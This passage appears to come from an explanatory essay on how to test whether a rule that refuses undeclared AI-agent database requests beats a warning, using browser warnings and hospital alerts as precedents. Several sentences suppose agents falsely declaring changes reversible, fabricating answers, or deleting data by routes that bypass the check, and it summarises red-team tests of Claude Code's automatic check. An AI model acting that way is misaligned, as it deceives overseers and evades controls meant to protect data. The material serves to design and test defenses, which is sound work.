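*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for the change. The share of page visits using HTTPS rose from about 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then mostly stopped rising. The remaining few percent were still a lot of visits, so a warning on every one would have been very disruptive.

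Google therefore removed many of the warnings that would have done little good. Chrome doesn't warn about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, because they can't easily get a trusted certificate and only someone on the same local network could attack them. Excluding these addresses makes the most difference on Linux, where HTTPS accounts for 84% of all visits but nearly 97% of visits to public sites. Chrome also doesn't repeat the warning for a site the user visits regularly. Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most insecure visits, and many of these companies used HTTP only to redirect people to a secure page.

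In the Chrome 141 experiment, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Early figures from the full rollout are lower, with nearly 95% of desktop users seeing no warning in a given week and under 1% seeing three or more (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*).

These figures are good evidence that the warning is too rare to cause much habituation. They don't measure how many people click through it or how many attacks it stops. Google argued for its benefit on the grounds that an attacker needs only one insecure connection. This is a reasonable basis for a warning that people can dismiss or turn off. Blocking insecure sites outright would require evidence about what people would lose, since some still depend on sites that have no secure version.

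The company with the customer database could follow the same order. Before enforcing the requirement, it could have the software fill in the backup field where possible and stop asking about commands that only read data. If that cut undeclared requests from 200 in 1,000 to 30, refusing them would interrupt far less work.

### What to measure

The share of undeclared requests shows how disruptive refusing them would be, but not whether refusing them would prevent any harm. The company needs several other metrics to determine that.

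| Measure | How to get it | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests without the declaration | Count them in the log | If it is high, fix the form before refusing anything |
| Harm among undeclared requests that went ahead | Trace what each one did, weeks later | If it is no higher than among declared requests, drop the rule or ask a different question |
| Catch rate on planted requests | Mix invented harmful requests into normal work | If it is high, a warning is enough |
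| Share of overrides that were correct | Have a second person judge a sample | If most were correct, narrow the rule |
| Wrongful refusals | Review what the rule stops, or would have stopped | If many harmless requests can't get through, keep the warning |
| Time to comply | Measure from the refusal to an accepted request | If it takes seconds, refusing is cheap |
| Use of other routes | Compare the database's own log with the approvals | If changes appear without an approval, close that route first |

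Measuring harm only among requests that went ahead understates the risk of undeclared requests as a whole, because it excludes whatever the reviewers stopped. Harm also takes time to appear. For example, nobody might notice the phone numbers are gone until the sales team refreshes its spreadsheet at the end of the month.

Hindsight can bias judgments of overrides. If the second person knows that a deletion caused trouble, the approval will look careless even if it was reasonable at the time. The second person should judge the approval using only what the reviewer saw, and then separately check whether a backup existed. If the approval was reasonable given the information shown but turned out to be wrong, the warning should be improved to include better information.

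When measuring wrongful refusals, the company should separately count harmless requests that never get through or get through too late to be useful. In the database example, nearly every first refusal would be wrongful, but most would hardly matter if the agent could resubmit within seconds.

The case for refusing undeclared requests is strong when they are often harmful, reviewers miss the planted ones despite a clear warning, and agents can supply the declaration quickly and truthfully. If reviewers catch many more of the planted requests once the screen shows the missing fact, the company should try that screen before refusing requests. It should drop the rule if declarations are missing as often from harmless requests as from harmful ones and supplying them doesn't change anyone's decision.

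### Four ways to test a rule

Different study designs answer different parts of the question.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Log-only replay | Which requests the rule would have stopped | How agents and reviewers would react |
| Before-and-after comparison | What happened once the rule took effect | Whether the rule caused it |
| Random assignment by team | The rule's effect on common outcomes | Its effect on rare disasters, unless the trial is huge |
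| Planted requests | How many harmful requests get through | How common harmful requests really are |

A log-only replay is the easiest test, since the company can run the rule on last month's requests in an afternoon. But the agents that made those requests faced no refusals. Once refusals start, an agent may find a backup, write "can be undone" without checking, or delete the data some other way, and the company can't tell from the replay which it will do.

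A before-and-after comparison captures these reactions, but it also picks up unrelated changes. Companies often tighten a rule after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. Several months of earlier data would show whether the improvement is larger than the usual month-to-month variation. It also helps to compare the results with those of a team whose rules stayed the same.

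Random assignment deals with most of these problems. The company should assign whole teams instead of single requests, because a reviewer who saw refusals on some requests and warnings on others would carry habits from one to the other. If every team will get the rule eventually, the company can draw lots to decide the order in which teams get it.

The drawback is that rare harms need enormous numbers. Suppose 1% of requests do lasting damage and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%. With unrelated requests, it would need about 4,700 in each group. But requests from one team resemble each other, so each additional one provides less new information. The usual correction divides the number of requests by

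1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the number of requests per team and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between teams. With 100 requests per team and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so a team's 100 requests carry as much information as about 17 unrelated ones. The trial would then need about 280 teams in each group. Most companies can use such a trial to measure delays and missing declarations, but not lasting damage.

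The company can get around this shortage by planting as many harmful requests as it needs. Planted requests can also test the refusal itself. Some could leave the field blank, while others could name a backup that does not exist or a real one that leaves out the customer table.

Planted tests become less informative if the people who maintain the rule adjust it to pass them. When Apollo Research tested Claude Code's automatic check with invented attacks, it shared one set with Anthropic and withheld another. Anthropic's strengthened check caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. A company could likewise keep some of its planted requests secret from whoever writes the rule.

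### What a clean record can show

A trial may find no wrongful refusals at all, but this does not make the true rate zero. Suppose engineers review 300 harmless requests that the rule refused and find that every one eventually got through. If the true rate of lost requests were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If a test of 300 cases finds no problems, the true problem rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases tested. With 30 clean cases, the rate could be as high as about 10%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases.

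Finding even a few lost requests raises the limit considerably:

| Lost requests in 300 | Observed rate | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

The same calculation applies to harm. Finding no harmful requests among 300 undeclared ones would not justify dropping the rule, because it takes about 570 with none harmful to show that the harmful share is below the 0.53% threshold in the cost example.

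The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample and independent of each other. If one script made 250 of the 300 requests, the company has mostly tested that script. Similarly, Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempted attacks on Claude Code succeeded in automatic mode, but these were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4%. If every repeat of a scenario ends the same way, there are only 72 independent cases, and the limit is about 4%.

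The absence of successful attacks also says little about a check if few would have succeeded without it. With permission checks switched off, the same kind of attack succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average, so the test could hardly have shown whether the automatic check helped.

### Alerts that malfunction

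A rule can pass every test and still go wrong later. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, between January and June 2023, excluding standard alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of the alerts produced nearly half of all overrides.

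Several of the eleven alerts appeared at the wrong time or to the wrong person. The most frequent one notified physicians that nobody had verified which medications a patient takes at home. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action 99% of the time. Pharmacists and physicians share this task, and the alert appeared whenever a physician opened the record before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert, about incomplete blood transfusion records, prompted staff for documentation they could not complete during the visit.

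An alert can also stop working well when nobody has changed it. In April 2023, overrides rose sharply, mostly at one location, for an alert that told staff a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Technical staff found no errors in its logic and no changes to the software. But around that time, the hospital system had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, and the alert no longer fitted the way people worked. It was originally meant to help infection-control administrators, and the hospital only later had it interrupt nurses and physicians. The panel of more than thirty experts who reviewed the hospital's alerts was not familiar with this one.

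Dashboards could show that the alert had changed but not why, so Al Wahsh and colleagues interviewed the people who used it. They also changed how the hospital supervises alerts. Previously, whoever proposed a new alert reported on it within three months. The hospital now also monitors alerts continuously, which can catch a problem that starts in the second year.

Auditing matters even more for a hard requirement, because a faulty refusal stops work. For the database rule, the company could have the software submit two invented requests every night, one with a blank field, which the rule should refuse, and one with a valid backup, which it should accept. The company should also investigate whenever the number of refusals doubles or halves, the threshold Al Wahsh and colleagues used for a new trend. A sudden drop may mean that agents have learned to fill in the field, but it may also mean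 that the rule has stopped working or that requests are bypassing it.

### A rollout plan for the database rule

Suppose the company receives 1,000 database requests a month, 200 of which omit whether the change can be undone. Under the proposed rule, the software returns these to the agent, which must name a backup or answer "unknown". If it answers "unknown", the request goes to the reviewer as a permanent deletion. The plan below sets its limits in advance so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. The limits are based on the invented costs from the earlier example.

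| Stage | Length | Move to the next stage if |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the rule on the last 300 undeclared requests | One week | At least 5 did lasting damage or would have |
| Warn reviewers, with 60 planted requests | One month | Reviewers stop fewer than 30 of the 60 |
| Refuse for half of the teams, chosen by lot, with 60 new planted requests | Two months | At most 4 harmless requests are lost, and at most 17 planted requests get through |
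| Refuse for every team | Six months, then a review | The owner renews the rule |

If the engineers reach the limit of 5 in the first stage, the true share of harmful requests is very unlikely to be below 0.53%. If they find between 1 and 4, the evidence is unclear and the company should keep logging.

For the second stage, if 3% of undeclared requests are harmful, the cost formula gives a break-even catch rate of about 61%. Below that rate, refusing undeclared requests costs less than warning about them. If reviewers stop fewer than 30 of the 60 planted requests, chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. If they stop 44 or more, the company can keep the warning. If they stop 30 to 43, it has reason to improve the warning and test it again. The planted requests raise the share of harmful requests from 1% to almost 7%, which may make reviewers more alert than usual, so a poor result is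 particularly convincing.

In the third stage, the planted requests arrive with the field filled in, some of them falsely, because an agent might do the same after being refused. Even if reviewers had caught half of the harmful requests after a warning, refusing would still be worthwhile as long as fewer than about 41% got through. A result of 17 out of 60, or about 28%, is safely below that.

The teams in this stage will probably send about 194 harmless undeclared requests in two months. If 4 or fewer are lost, the company can be 95% confident that the true share of harmless requests lost is under 5%. With a catch rate of 17%, refusing would be worthwhile on cost alone even if the company lost more than a quarter of its harmless requests, but developers would probably find a way around the rule long before losses got that high.

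Testing also costs money. In the cost example, refusing saved about $26,000 for every 200 undeclared requests, and each extra month of warnings would cost this company that amount. It could immediately refuse requests with blank fields for the few actions that could cause a loss it would not survive, such as deleting a whole table or the backups, and use the slower plan for everything else.

The engineer on call can still lift the rule for a single command during an outage. If engineers do this more than three times in a month, the rule's owner checks whether the rule is too broad or the exception is too easy to use.

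**Stopping rule.** The company goes back to a warning as soon as one of these happens:

- A refusal delays the repair of an outage by more than 15 minutes.
- A fifth harmless request is lost during the third stage.
- The software can't reach the backup system for more than an hour.

Someone who did not write the rule should have the power to stop it without calling a meeting. An ethics board had this role in Strom's warfarin trial. The warning and its settings should stay in place throughout, so that switching back takes minutes. If an agent deletes data without going through the workflow, the company should suspend the agent and close that route, since a more lenient rule would not solve the problem.

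The company should finish each stage even when early results are good. If it checked every week and moved on at the first favorable count, it would sometimes be acting on a chance result.

After six months, the owner reviews the rule by repeating the planted tests and checking a new sample of refusals. The review should happen sooner if the company changes AI models, because the new agent may fill in the field more reliably or make up more convincing answers. If nobody has renewed the rule by the review date, the software goes back to giving a warning and notifies the owner's manager.
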